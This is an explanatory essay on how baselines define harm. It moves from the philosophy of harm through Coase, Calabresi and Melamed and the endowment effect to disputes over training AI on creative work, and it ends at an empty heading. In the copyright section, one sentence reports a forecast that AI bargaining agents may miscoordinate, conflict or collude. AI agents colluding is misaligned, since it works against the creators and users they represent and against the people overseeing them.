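# Circular baselines in defining what counts as harm from an AI system

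## What a baseline is and how it can become circular

In ethics, law and economics, a baseline is the situation people compare with someone's actual situation to judge whether an event harmed that person. Harming people is commonly understood as making them worse off. On this view, any claim that an AI system harmed someone needs a baseline, because "worse off" is a comparison. Some baselines describe plain facts, such as how the person was doing last year. Others depend on an entitlement, which is a legal or moral claim to have, keep or control something, or to have others refrain from doing something. People often defend an entitlement by pointing to the harm that would follow if others ignored it. If that harm exists only if the entitlement is assumed to hold, the defence is circular, and a baseline built on it is a circular baseline.

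Consider a translator who earned 50 a year, in thousands of dollars, from one client. The client adopts an AI translation system and keeps her on to correct its output, and she now earns 30. Had the client not bought this system, it would have bought a rival one that needed slightly more correction, and she would have earned 32. Her loss depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Income in the baseline | Actual income | Loss |
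|---|---|---|---|
| The past | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| What would otherwise have happened | 32 | 30 | 2 |
| A right to the client's custom | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| No right to the client's custom | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The zero in the last row means that if the client was free to spend its money as it liked, it owed the translator only what it chose to pay, so she has lost nothing she was owed. She may still be worse off than before.

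The first and third rows give the same loss only by coincidence. If the client had signed a contract raising her pay to 55, the loss would be 25 against what the client owed her and still 20 against the past. If her only right was to a notice period worth 8, the third row's baseline would be 38 and the loss 8.

All of these calculations have the same form:

harm = max(0, welfare in the baseline − actual welfare)

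The zero keeps a gain from counting as a negative harm. If the translator had ended up earning 60, subtracting that from the past earnings would give −10, and the harm would be zero. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare explain that such formulas use a real number to represent how good each possible state of the world is, and count an event that lowers the number as a harm. The notes build two models on this idea: the historical model compares how the person is now with how they were before, and the counterfactual model compares it with how they would have been without the event.

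Income stands in for welfare here, and whether it is a good stand-in is a separate question. Gardner, in *What is Harming?*, adopts a distinction from the philosopher Victor Tadros between the "currency" of harm (what it is about a life that gets worse) and its "measure" (how the worsening relates to the event). Two people could agree on the currency and on exactly how much the translator earns, and still disagree about whether the harm is 20, 2 or nothing. The formula doesn't resolve that disagreement, because it works with any baseline.

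### Reasons for choosing one baseline over another

Gardner lists three possible measures: a person may be worse off than she was, than she otherwise would have been, or than she should have been. Using the past as the baseline avoids guessing at events that never happened, but it mixes the effects of the event under examination with those of everything else that went on at the time. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, gives the example of a patient whose treatment slows a worsening disease without stopping it. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before, so on the past baseline the treatment was a harm, which is plainly wrong. Immerman concludes that a good baseline holds outside factors constant. If a recession had caused part of the translator's drop from 50, the past baseline would attribute that part to the AI system as well.

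This is much of the appeal of the counterfactual comparative account, which holds that an event harms someone if and only if they would have been better off without it. But this baseline also requires a choice. The figure of 32 is based on comparing the purchase of this system with the purchase of its rival. If the purchase is instead judged as a decision to automate the work at all, the alternative is presumably the old arrangement, and the loss is 20 again. The vendor will prefer the first comparison and the translator the second, and both can truthfully say they are comparing the actual world with what would otherwise have happened.

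Some philosophers still defend a historical baseline. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) does so within a causal account of harming. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, also favours historical worsening as the test of whether harm occurred, but argues that courts should often set compensation by asking what would have happened without the wrong. A person may therefore reasonably use one baseline to decide whether harm occurred and another to set compensation.

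The third measure, what should have been, gives a moralised baseline, which is set by what people ought to do or what others owe them. Perry recounts a case in which a doctor treats a patient and improves his condition, but through negligence improves it less than she should have. Suppose the patient's health stood at 40, would have fallen to 30 without treatment, rose to 60, and would have reached 80 with competent care. He is better off than he was and than he would have been without treatment, so either comparison gives a harm of zero. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg nevertheless held that the doctor harmed him. In a footnote in *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming* (1986), Feinberg accepted that his test should perhaps compare the patient's state with what it would be had the doctor acted "as he should have". The harm is then 20, but applying the test now requires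 a prior account of the doctor's duty.

Sometimes people disagree even about the starting point. Andrew Jason Cohen (2018), in *Harm*, calls this the baseline problem and describes a woman drowning in a lake while a man in a boat turns away from her. If the baseline is the statistical norm, a person on dry land, then he sets back her interests by leaving, because he keeps her below it. If the baseline is her condition when he found her, then leaving doesn't set back her interests. Cohen chooses the second baseline, though he agrees that it would be wrong to leave her. He reasons that we must take people as they are. That is a substantive position about what bystanders do to others, and people who disagree with it will count the harm differently.

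### Two senses of harm

Feinberg also gave the best-known explanation of why such disagreements are easy to miss. In *Harm to Others* (1984), he noted that "harm" can mean either a setback to an interest, which is something a person has a stake in, or a wrong, which is unjust treatment of someone. He was working on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which says that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. For that principle, he counted a setback as harm only if it also wronged the person who suffered it. His example is someone so frail that a sneeze could knock him over. The fall would set back his interests, but he cannot demand that the government stop other people from sneezing.

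Legal and ordinary uses of "harm" differ in the same way. Feinberg noted in *Harm and Self-Interest* that an earthquake can do enormous harm in the ordinary sense, but that in the "usual legal sense" a person suffers harm only when a human being invades an interest. Andrew Jason Cohen applies the stricter sense to money. Someone who has less money than a year ago is worse off, but on his account is in a harmed condition only if a wrong caused the loss. By that standard, the fall from 50 to 30 does not yet show that anyone harmed the translator.

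Arguments go wrong when they start with one sense of "harm" and end with the other. Someone might argue that adopting the AI system harmed the translator because she lost 20, that whoever harms another must pay, and that the client therefore owes her 20. The first step is sound if "harm" means a setback. But the rule about paying is plausible only if "harm" means a wrongful setback, since otherwise the sneezer would have to pay too. To repair the argument, its defender has to show that the client wronged the translator, for instance because she had a right to the client's business.

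Suppose the defender says that the translator had this right because taking the work away harmed her. If "harmed" means only that she suffered a setback, in this case a fall in income, the defender is claiming that every setback gives its victim a right against whoever caused it. People don't accept that for sneezes or ordinary business competition. If "harmed" means that she suffered a wrongful setback, the defender has assumed the right in question.

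The first of two ways to avoid this problem is to keep morality out of the definition of harm. Feinberg's full analysis required fault, the absence of any excuse or justification, and the violation of a right. Perry objects that this begs an important question, since it rules out by definition any theory that would hold people liable without fault. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, makes a similar point with a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars. Whether a thief took the money or the billionaire mislaid it affects whether anyone wronged him but, in Rabenberg's view, not whether he was harmed. On this usage, the translator may well have suffered harm, but what the client owes her remains open.

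The other way to set a baseline is to include moral criteria in it. The political philosopher Joseph Raz held that one can harm people by leaving them worse off than they "should then be", even if they are no worse off than before. Tahzib argues in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* that if we must know people's rights before we can tell whether they suffered harm, then harm cannot explain why they have those rights. Tahzib accepts this, and treats talk of harm as shorthand for whatever theory of justice supplies the rights. Feinberg had already conceded that without added moral criteria the harm principle is a "mere empty receptacle". Either approach is coherent on its own, but combining them is circular, because someone then builds a right into the measurement of harm and offers that measurement as evidence for the right.

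### Felix Cohen and the trade name

Courts made this mistake long before anyone made it about software. Felix Cohen's *Transcendental Nonsense and the Functional Approach* (1935), an essay from the American legal realist movement, examined how courts protected trade names. Under the older theory, the law protected buyers from inferior goods sold under misleading labels. By the 1930s, courts were forbidding rivals to use a name even when there was no risk of confusing buyers. They reasoned, in Cohen's reconstruction, that a firm creates a thing of value when its advertising or quality makes buyers respond to a name, that a thing of value is property, and that whoever creates property deserves protection against those who would take it.

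The flaw is in the first step. Cohen pointed out that if any firm could sell soap as "Palmolive", the name would be worth no more to one of them than a convenient size or shape of package. The name is valuable to a single firm because courts stop others from using it. Courts that refused protection could argue just as well that the name is worthless to any one firm, so it is not property and there is nothing to protect. Cohen judged the argument for protection "as conclusive or inconclusive as the opposite vicious circle".

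Suppose the name is worth 10 to the firm if courts protect it and 0 if they do not, and courts follow the rule "protect a name if and only if it has value". Courts that already protect the name comply with the rule by continuing, because the name has value, and courts that do not protect it also comply by continuing, because it has none. The rule is therefore consistent with both policies and gives no reason to choose either. The same is true of the harm a rival does by using the name, which is 10 if the baseline is exclusive use and 0 if it is common use.

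A real name might keep some of its value, say 2 out of 10, even if every competitor could print it, because some buyers would still seek out the original maker. A court could point to that 2 without circularity, but not to the other 8, which exists only if competitors are barred from printing the name. The court would still have to explain why the 2 deserves protection.

Cohen thought the question could be answered. He listed things a court could ask instead: whether there are enough equally attractive words that a second seller loses nothing by avoiding the first seller's, whether firms need exclusive rights before they will use the most attractive word, and whether trade names help consumers buy wisely or make it easier to deceive them. A court can ask these questions without assuming that the firm already owns the word, so the answers could provide an independent ground for choosing a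 baseline, meaning a reason that does not already assume the verdict about harm. Harvard's *Legal Theory* reads Cohen as objecting that the advocates of wider protection had given no social or economic justification for it, whatever his private doubts about the protection itself.

### Circular arguments, value premises and feedback

People apply the word "circular" to three different things, and only one of them is a fallacy.

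A circular argument uses its conclusion as support for itself. The translator had a right to the client's custom because losing it harmed her, and losing it harmed her because she had a right to it. One can check for this by striking out every mention of harm and looking at what still supports the right. Here nothing does. (A circular definition is a milder matter. Feinberg admitted that his own definition of an interest, in terms of standing to gain or lose, was strictly speaking circular, and kept it because it was useful.)

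A verdict that rests on a value premise defended elsewhere is not circular, even if it depends almost entirely on that premise. Suppose the client had signed a contract to buy 50 of work this year. The baseline is then moralised, and the loss of 20 counts as a wrong only because the contract binds. But the case for keeping contracts does not depend on calling this loss a harm, so it still holds if the word "harm" is removed. Someone may still think the contract unfair or unenforceable, but that would be a dispute about contracts. If nobody has defended the premise, the argument is incomplete rather than circular.

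Whether a baseline is circular can therefore depend on what else its user believes. Immerman discusses an account on which you harm people if you leave them worse off than they would have been had you done the moral minimum. That account is circular only if its user also explains moral obligation partly through a duty to do no harm.

Feedback is a causal loop in which past rulings or conduct change the facts that set the next baseline. Suppose courts begin ordering clients to compensate translators whom they replace. Clients start paying 5 in advance for a release from such claims, and after a few years translators count on the money. A client who then refuses to pay leaves a translator 5 worse off than the year before. That loss is real and correctly measured. But it is a fallacy to cite the 5 as proof that the courts were right to order compensation, since the payments exist only because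 of those orders. Felix Cohen saw the same feedback in trade names, where he thought courts were creating new wealth while claiming only to recognise it.

The same test applies to each of the cases that follow. It consists of identifying the entitlement that the baseline assumes, if any, and checking what supports that entitlement apart from the claim of harm. If the remaining support is a market price or an established practice, one also has to check whether earlier rulings produced it. The first case is a dispute between a doctor and a confectioner in which, the economist Ronald Coase argued, sparing either party means harming the other.

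## Coase's doctor and confectioner: who harms whom before rights are assigned

A confectioner in Wigmore Street, London, used two mortars and pestles, one in place for over 60 years and the other for over 26. A doctor moved into neighbouring premises in Wimpole Street, and for eight years the machinery did him no harm. Then he built a consulting room at the end of his garden, against the kitchen where the machinery stood, and found that the noise and vibration kept him from listening to his patients' chests. He sued, and in Sturges v Bridgman (1879) the court ordered the confectioner to stop.

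In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) used the case to argue that the problem is reciprocal, because sparing the doctor harms the confectioner. He was criticizing economists, who usually saw one party harming another in such disputes and asked how to restrain the first. The court has to decide which of the two may harm the other, and Coase thought it should aim to avoid the more serious harm.

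Suppose that running the machinery adds 50 a year to the confectioner's income and takes 40 a year from the doctor's. The harm then depends on which state of affairs serves as the baseline:

| Baseline | Harm if the machinery runs | Harm if the court stops it |
|---|---|---|
| A quiet consulting room | Doctor loses 40 | None |
| A working kitchen | None | Confectioner loses 50 |

The counterfactual comparative account doesn't settle who harms whom. The doctor would be better off without the noise and the confectioner without the court order, so both the noise and the order count as harms. Using the past as the baseline favours the confectioner, whose mortars were there long before the consulting room. English law can turn long use into a right, but the judges held that there had been no nuisance until the doctor built his room, so the earlier years did not count. The confectioner recalled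 that an invalid lady had once asked him not to start before eight in the morning, but the court thought her complaint too trifling to matter.

Coase found a clearer example in Bryant v Lefever. A man's neighbours rebuilt their house with a higher wall and stacked timber on the roof, after which his chimneys smoked whenever he lit a fire. A jury awarded him £40, but the Court of Appeal reversed the award. Lord Justice Bramwell reasoned that the man caused the nuisance himself by lighting fires so near the wall. Coase replied that both parties caused it, since removing either the wall or the fires would have ended the smoke. Only someone who takes the wall as given can blame the fires alone, and the judges took it as given because they had decided that the neighbours had a right to build it. It would have been circular to then defend that right by saying that the man caused the smoke. Bramwell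 avoided this by also arguing that even if the neighbours did cause the nuisance, they had a right to do so.

Harm in Feinberg's sense of a wrong has no direction until someone assigns a right. The doctor's 40 and the confectioner's 50 are still real setbacks before any court rules, and each has a definite victim, but there is not yet a reason to treat one as the harm and the other as the cost of preventing it.

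### Cattle, crops and a payment that reverses

Coase used the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land to show what assigning the right changes. The crop sells for $1 a ton, so each ton lost is a dollar lost. The first three columns below are Coase's. The last is an added assumption about what each extra steer earns the rancher, before any payment for crops.

| Steers | Total crop loss | Crop loss from the last steer | Rancher's gain from the last steer |
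|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 | $5 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 | $4 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 | $2 |
| 4 | $10 | $4 | $0 |

The first two steers are worth more than the crops they destroy, but the third is worth less than the crops it destroys. Two steers therefore give the greatest combined value, $9 in gains minus $3 in lost crops.

If the rancher is liable for the damage, he stops at two steers and pays the farmer $3, because a third steer would bring him $2 but cost him another $3 in compensation.

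If the rancher isn't liable, he would keep three steers, because the third still earns him $2. But the farmer would pay up to $3 to have the third steer removed, and the rancher would accept anything above $2, so they might agree on $2.50. The farmer would not pay enough to remove the second steer, which destroys $2 of crops and earns the rancher $4, so the herd is again two.

| | Rancher liable | Rancher not liable |
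|---|---|---|
| Herd after bargaining | 2 | 2 |
| Crops lost | $3 | $3 |
| Payment | Rancher pays farmer $3 | Farmer pays rancher $2.50 |
| Rancher's gain | $6 | $11.50 |
| Farmer's loss | $0 | $5.50 |

The land use is the same because the third steer costs the rancher something either way. He must pay compensation for it under one rule and gives up a payment he could have had under the other. The Coase theorem generalizes this: if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will put resources to the same use whoever holds the right. The right still matters to the parties, because changing who holds it moves $5.50 from one to the other.

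The parties can also influence the baseline. If the rancher isn't liable for crop damage, the amount the farmer will pay depends on the herd he expects if he pays nothing. In Coase's example, he would pay up to $6 to end the cattle-raising altogether if he expected three steers, and up to $9, the annual cost of a fence, if he expected four. The rancher therefore has a reason to threaten a larger herd than he wants. If the rancher is liable, the farmer has a similar opportunity. Coase imagined a strip of land where a crop worth $10 would cost $11 to grow, so normally nobody would plant it. If the rancher must pay for any crops his cattle trample, the farmer can plant the strip, or threaten to, and collect a payment for leaving it bare. Coase treated such manoeuvres as preliminaries that don't affect the final use of the land. But they do change the payments, so a payment is poor evidence of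 how much harm someone would otherwise have suffered.

Coase called costless bargaining a "very unrealistic assumption". People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. In the example, cutting the herd from three steers to two creates a joint gain of only $1 ($3 of crops saved less $2 of beef lost). If a deal costs $1.50 to arrange, a rancher who isn't liable keeps three steers, and combined value falls from $6 to $5. A liable rancher still keeps two if damages cost little to collect. The liability rule therefore determines how people use the land as well as who pays, and Coase thought judges should take that into account as far as they could without making the law too uncertain.

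### The entitlement comes before the price

A court that accepts all this still has two decisions to make, which Calabresi and Melamed (1972) set out in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. The state must first decide which side has the entitlement, such as to make noise or to have silence, because otherwise the stronger party wins. It must also decide how to protect the entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement has to buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it by paying a value that a court or other public body sets. Under a rule of inalienability, the holder may not sell it, at least in some circumstances.

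Leaving inalienability aside, the doctor and the confectioner could face any of four rules:

| Holder of the entitlement | Property rule | Liability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | The confectioner must stop unless the doctor agrees to a price | The confectioner may continue if he pays damages set by the court |
| Confectioner | The doctor must buy silence at a price the confectioner accepts | The doctor may stop the machinery if he pays compensation set by the court |

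Calabresi and Melamed added the rule in the bottom right corner, which legal writers had mostly overlooked. They favoured liability rules where bargaining tends to fail. In their example, 1,000 owners value their land at $8,000 each, or $8 million in all, and 100,000 townspeople would each pay $100, or $10 million in all, to have it as a park. Everyone could gain from a sale, but it may collapse because some owners will hold out for a larger share and some townspeople will understate what the park is worth to them. Officials can avoid this by setting the price, but they may get it wrong.

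A court has to decide whether the doctor is entitled to quiet before it can measure the harm to him. When it awards him damages, it compares his position with the quiet he was entitled to. The resulting figure of 40 depends on that entitlement, so it can't be the reason for granting it.

The state can't avoid the choice by staying out, either. Calabresi and Melamed point out that when the law leaves a loss with the victim of a car accident, it protects the driver's entitlement not to pay, since the police would stop the victim's friends from taking the money by force. The legal economist Robert Hale had made the same argument about whole economies in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). He argued that the bargains of a supposedly free market depend on property law. A person with no money may not eat food that belongs to others, and so must accept terms from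 someone who will pay him. In a later essay, *Bargaining, Duress, and Economic Liberty*, Hale wrote that free contract involved "more coercion" than people generally realised, and a larger role for law. If that is right, the distribution of income before a new regulation results partly from older rules, and the regulation's opponents can't treat that distribution as neutral merely because it came first.

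Cass Sunstein applied this idea to constitutional law in "Lochner's Legacy" (1987). In Lochner v New York (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. According to Bernstein's *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003), Sunstein thought the justices' main mistake was to see market ordering under the common law as part of nature. They used it as the baseline for judging legislation, so redistributive laws looked like departures that needed special justification. Bernstein disputed the history, and Sunstein, in *Reply* (2003), agreed that his earlier article "was not a work of legal history". The logical point doesn't depend on what the justices believed. Someone who objects to a law because it takes from employers what the common law gave them still has to justify the common-law rule.

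There can be reasons to favour existing rules, since people plan around them and sudden changes disrupt those plans. The Sturges judges relied on something similar when the defence warned that a newcomer could build a house among the tanneries of Bermondsey and shut them down. They answered that what is a nuisance in elegant Belgrave Square might not be one in Bermondsey, where a trade was already established. This standard reinforces itself, because if courts tolerate tanneries in a district, more tanners arrive, and the next court finds a district devoted to tanning. The tanners do rely on the earlier rulings, but their numbers don't show that the first rulings were right.

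### Whether efficiency can choose the baseline

Efficiency seems to offer a good way to assign the right without first deciding who is harming whom. A court could give the right to whoever values it more, or to whoever would end up with it after costless bargaining. On the figures above, the machinery is worth 50 and the quiet 40, so the machinery should run.

This works only if the values stay the same whoever holds the right. Calabresi and Melamed saw that they may not, because a person who owns the right to silence is richer than one who has to buy it, and richer people may be willing to give up more money for silence. The efficient amount of noise can therefore depend on who starts with the right, even when bargaining is free.

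There is also a psychological reason, which is that people will often pay much less for something (their willingness to pay) than they would accept to part with it (their willingness to accept). Suppose the doctor would pay at most 40 a year for quiet but, once he had a right to it, would not give it up for less than 70. The confectioner values the machinery at 50 in either case. If the doctor holds the right, the confectioner offers at most 50, the doctor refuses, and the room stays quiet. If the confectioner holds it, the doctor offers at most 40, the confectioner refuses, and the machinery runs. Whichever way the court rules, it can say afterwards that the party who values the right more holds it. The same circularity appears in Felix Cohen's trade-name example, where protection and free use each looked justified once it was in place.

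Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, tested whether such gaps survive in a real market. First, 44 Cornell students traded tokens that each student could redeem for a different stated sum. Theory predicted 33 trades over three rounds, and the students made 33. The experimenters then gave every second student a coffee mug that sold for $6 at the bookstore. Since they had handed out the mugs without regard to who liked them, about half of the 22 should have changed hands. Over four rounds, any one of which could be the one that counted, the students made 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades instead of 11 each time. The median seller wanted $5.25 in every round, while the median buyer offered $2.75 in the first and $2.25 after that.

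The token rounds used the same rules, so confusion or transaction costs are unlikely to explain the gap between selling and buying prices. Another experiment, with 77 students, tested whether differences in wealth could explain it. Sellers received a mug and named a selling price, buyers named a buying price, and choosers said at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Sellers and choosers would both leave with either a mug or cash, yet the median values were $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. Most of the gap therefore came from reluctance to give up something already owned.

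In another experiment, closer to Coase's own setting, 35 pairs of students bargained face to face. When one partner held a ticket worth $3 to its owner and $5 to the other, 29 pairs made a deal. When one partner held a chocolate bar, 7 pairs traded, compared with the 17.5 expected if ownership made no difference.

How far this carries over to nuisance disputes is uncertain. Kahneman and colleagues reported that the gap did not shrink systematically with practice, but in one of their experiments the ratio of the median selling price to the median buying price fell from 3.8 to 1.8 over five rounds. They expected little or no gap for goods that people hold only to resell or can easily replace, so a confectioner who cares only about profit may show none. But they expected owners to be reluctant to sell a pleasant view, and a quiet room seems similar.

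Even a large gap between the doctor's buying price and selling price undermines the efficiency test only when the confectioner's value lies between them, here between 40 and 70. In that range, whichever ruling the court makes justifies itself. If the machinery were worth 90, it should run whichever figure the court uses, and if it were worth 20, it should stop. In those cases, efficiency supports a ruling without depending on who starts with the right, at least as far as this problem goes. Inside the range, a court needs another reason to use the buying price or the selling price. It might use the choosers' price, on the theory that nobody owns the right yet, but that is also a choice of baseline.

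Calabresi and Melamed's approach relies less on these valuations. When it is unclear whether an activity is worth its costs, they would often put the costs on the party who can avoid them most cheaply. If a soundproof wall costs the doctor 15 and moving the mortars costs the confectioner 25, the doctor should bear the noise or build the wall. Builders' prices don't depend on who wins the lawsuit, so they are firmer evidence than what either man says quiet is worth. They support a rule about who should take precautions, but efficiency doesn't settle whether the doctor should also pay for the wall, which is a question about distribution.

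### Wrongdoers before any bargain

Many people think Coase's symmetry misses something obvious. A burglar is worse off when the police stop him, but we don't normally describe him and the householder as two parties with competing uses for the silver. Under theories of corrective justice, a person who wrongs another owes repair because of that wrong, whatever the two might have agreed in a bargain. The legal historian Brian Simpson criticised Coase's treatment of Sturges v Bridgman in 1996, and Coase responded. Campbell and Klaes (2016) write in *What Did Ronald Coase Know about the Law of Tort?* that Simpson wanted to show that Coase's discussion of the case failed as legal scholarship, and thereby expose deeper ethical and theoretical faults in his approach.

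A follower of Coase can reply that calling someone a burglar already assumes that the silver belongs to the householder, just as the judges in Bryant assumed there was a right to build the wall. Calabresi and Melamed asked why the law doesn't simply charge a robber the value of what he took. They observed that moral answers rely on a duty not to rob, without explaining why anyone should have that duty, and they gave an economic answer instead. A court's valuation is only an estimate, so a robber's willingness to pay it doesn't show that he values the goods more than the owner does. The robber could also have made the owner an offer, whereas a careless driver can't negotiate with every stranger he might hit. Punishment beyond the value of the goods keeps people from turning every property rule into a liability rule.

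The reply is right that a wrong presupposes a right, but that doesn't mean only efficiency can support rights. Someone can defend a right not to be assaulted by appealing to each person's authority over their own body, and that argument doesn't depend on any claim about harm. Where such a defence is available, the victim and the attacker are not in symmetrical positions, and corrective justice has the stronger argument.

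The doctor's case is harder because two reasons, both independent of the verdict about harm, point in opposite directions. The doctor can say that the noise crossed into his property while he sent nothing into the kitchen. The confectioner can say that he was there first. Courts have not consistently decided such cases by asking what crossed the boundary. In Bryant, Lord Justice Cotton stressed that the neighbours had sent no smoke onto the plaintiff's land and had only blocked its way out. But in Bass v Gregory (1890), a court made a landowner reopen a well that ventilated a pub's cellar, because the air had flowed through that defined channel for over forty years.

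### Creative work and AI firms

The dispute over training AI systems on creative work has the same reciprocal form. Letting firms copy freely may cost authors income, and requiring permission costs the firms and their users. Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, a preliminary draft, compare free use with strong property rights in a mathematical model. A number N of identical creators each choose a level of quality k, at a cost of ck²/2. One AI firm buys their work and sets the price per unit of quality. The creators can't sell directly to readers, and there are no transaction costs. Their works overlap to a degree ρ, which runs from 0 for unrelated works to nearly 1 for near-duplicates. The value of the combined material to the firm is

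K = Nk / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Under free use the price is zero, so nobody makes anything. Under strong rights, a creator who is offered a price p chooses quality p/c. To obtain quality k, the firm must therefore offer a price of ck and pay each creator ck², twice what the work cost to make. The firm maximises K minus these payments, whereas a planner who cared about total welfare would maximise K minus the creators' costs. The two solutions are

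best quality = 1 / (c(1 + (N − 1)ρ))

quality under strong rights = half of that

With ten creators, c = 1 and no overlap, the best quality is 1 and strong rights produce a quality of 0.5. If ρ rises to 0.5, these qualities fall to about 0.18 and 0.09, and the price falls from 0.5 to 0.09.

Farboodi and colleagues blame the shortfall on both the firm's market power and the overlap between works. But by their formula, quality is half the best level even without overlap, so the firm's power to set the price is enough to cause the halving. Overlap then lowers both the price and the best level. In an extended version of the model, highly original creators cut their quality to about half the best level, while those who follow the crowd keep roughly four-fifths of it or more. The draft's proposed remedy is an intermediary, similar to the societies that collect music royalties, that would bargain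 jointly for creators and subsidise original work.

In the model, the assignment of rights changes what people produce even without transaction costs. This seems to contradict Coase, but it results from how the model restricts bargaining. Under free use, the model fixes the price at zero, though a firm that may copy everything already published could still pay for work that doesn't yet exist. Under strong rights, the firm and the creators can't negotiate quality and a lump-sum payment together, though both could gain by doing so. These restrictions are impediments to negotiation, and Calabresi and Melamed warned that the Coase theorem requires that there be none.

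The planner's best outcome has an advantage as a baseline because it compares the value of what creators make with the cost of making it, without assuming that they own anything. It is therefore an independent ground of the kind Felix Cohen wanted courts to look for. However, the incentive argument supports paying for future work and has little bearing on books written before anyone trained a model on them. And if creators could sell to readers, as the draft plans to allow in a later version, free use need not reduce their output to zero.

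Other proposals try to make bargaining easier. In mid-2025 President Trump said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book because "it's not doable", which is an argument from transaction costs. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) responds that AI agents could negotiate access, credit and payment on behalf of creators and users. Jurcys and Fenwick count about 280 licensing deals between rightsholders and AI companies by April 2026, and argue that agents could bring individual creators into such a market. They also expect new failures, since agents may miscoordinate, conflict or collude, and they propose legal, technical and institutional supervision.

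Agents still need to know who holds the right when bargaining starts, and lawmakers disagree. A US Senate bill introduced in 2025 would require AI firms to get explicit consent, which would give creators an entitlement protected by a property rule. European law lets rights owners opt out of text and data mining, so a creator who does nothing has in effect given permission. If training counts as fair use, the firm holds the entitlement. A compulsory licence would leave the entitlement with creators but let firms use the work at an officially set price.

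Suppose a novelist's books are worth 10 to an AI firm, and keeping them out of training is worth 2 to her. If the firm needs her consent and both sides have agents who bargain flawlessly, they settle on a price between 2 and 10, perhaps 6. If the firm can use the books freely, her agent can offer it at most 2 not to train on them, and the firm declines. The firm trains on the books either way, and the only difference is whether she receives 6 or nothing. If she says free use harmed her by 6, she is using the consent requirement as her baseline, and the agents' skill at bargaining gives no reason to prefer that baseline.

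## The choking case and rival philosophical accounts of harm

The novelist and the AI firm disagree about who holds a right, so a baseline that didn't depend on rights would be useful. The counterfactual comparative account appears to supply one, because it defines harm only by comparison with how a person would have fared if an event had not occurred. But in 2005 the philosopher Alastair Norcross described a case in which that comparison seems to give the wrong answer, even though one person plainly attacks another.

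In the choking case, Bobby Knight, a basketball coach famous for his temper, grabs a philosopher by the neck and chokes her. In the original text, which Immerman quotes in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, the choking partly crushes her windpipe and does lasting damage to her voice box. Later writers mostly use a shorter version in which the victim is a man named Phil. Knight has been learning to manage his anger, and he would have dismembered Phil if he had not controlled himself.

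Hanna (2015), in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, states the counterfactual comparative account formally. It amounts to this:

event e harms person S overall if and only if (S's welfare in the closest world without e) > (S's welfare in the actual world)

A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, and the closest is the one most like the actual world. "Overall" means that all of the event's effects on the person are counted together. An injection that hurts but prevents an illness does harm in one respect, which philosophers call pro tanto harm, but is a benefit overall.

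Suppose Phil's welfare is 100 if Knight leaves him alone, 40 if Knight chokes him and 10 if Knight dismembers him. In the closest world without the choking, Knight dismembers him. This pre-emption problem means that, on this account, the harm of the choking is max(0, 10 − 40) = 0 and the choking is a benefit of 30.

The problem extends beyond one odd story. As Eggleston (2025) explains in *Some Acts Really Harm*, the more malevolent people are, the more often the account will class their attacks as benefits, because they would otherwise have done something worse. The account can also unfairly class kind acts as harms. In an example of Immerman's, someone cheers up a sad friend with a few kind words but would otherwise have taken her out for a meal, which would have cheered her up more. The account implies that the kind words harmed her.

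Defenders of the account have tried describing Knight's act differently. Fred Feldman's approach separates the choking from the attack. Without the choking, Phil would have suffered something worse, but without any attack he would have gone home unhurt, so the attack harmed him even if the choking didn't. Immerman replies that the choking itself injured Phil, and that an account of harm should be able to accommodate that.

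Hanna classifies acts by the agent's basic intentions and asks what would have happened if Knight had not meant to hurt Phil. Presumably he would have left him alone. But Immerman imagines a Knight who also believes that hitting people with a baseball bat improves their character. If this Knight had not been trying to hurt Phil, he would have hit him with the bat to help him, and Phil would have been even worse off, so the choking does not count as harm under Hanna's test. Hanna also defends the account by distinguishing overall harm from pro tanto harm, since Knight can harm Phil in one respect while leaving him better off overall.

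### A gift that Robin never gets

In 2012, Ben Bradley raised a second difficulty, the omission problem. In his example, Batman buys some golf clubs to give to Robin, who would have enjoyed them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. If Batman would otherwise have given them to Robin, keeping them leaves Robin worse off, so Batman harmed him under the account. Bradley objects that merely failing to benefit people isn't harming them.

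The account doesn't count every failure to give a gift as a harm. Hanna points out that if Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, the closest world without that decision may be one in which the idea never occurs to him, so Robin doesn't get the car there either. The clubs are different because Batman was about to give them away. Discussing a similar case, the philosopher Justin Klocksiem replies that someone who changes his mind so easily would probably not have given the present anyway. That may be true of a selfish giver, but not of someone who meant to give a hat until a snobbish fashion critic mocked it.

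Hanna accepts that Batman harmed Robin, though only slightly. The Joker harmed Robin by depriving him of a benefit, and did so only by changing Batman's mind. If the change of mind didn't harm Robin, it's hard to see how the Joker did. Preventing a benefit can clearly be harmful, as when a thief steals medicine from someone carrying it to a dying patient. Hanna suspects people deny that Batman harmed Robin because they tend to call an act harmful only when they think it's wrong.

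If Hanna is right, people resist saying that Batman harmed Robin partly because they think the clubs were never Robin's. That is a claim about entitlement, which a purely factual baseline leaves out. The medicine need not have belonged to the patient either. Another common defence of Batman is that he did nothing, but this fails in Immerman's variant, where Batman gives the clubs to the Joker. Giving them away is an act, yet many people would still deny that it harmed Robin.

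### Worse than before

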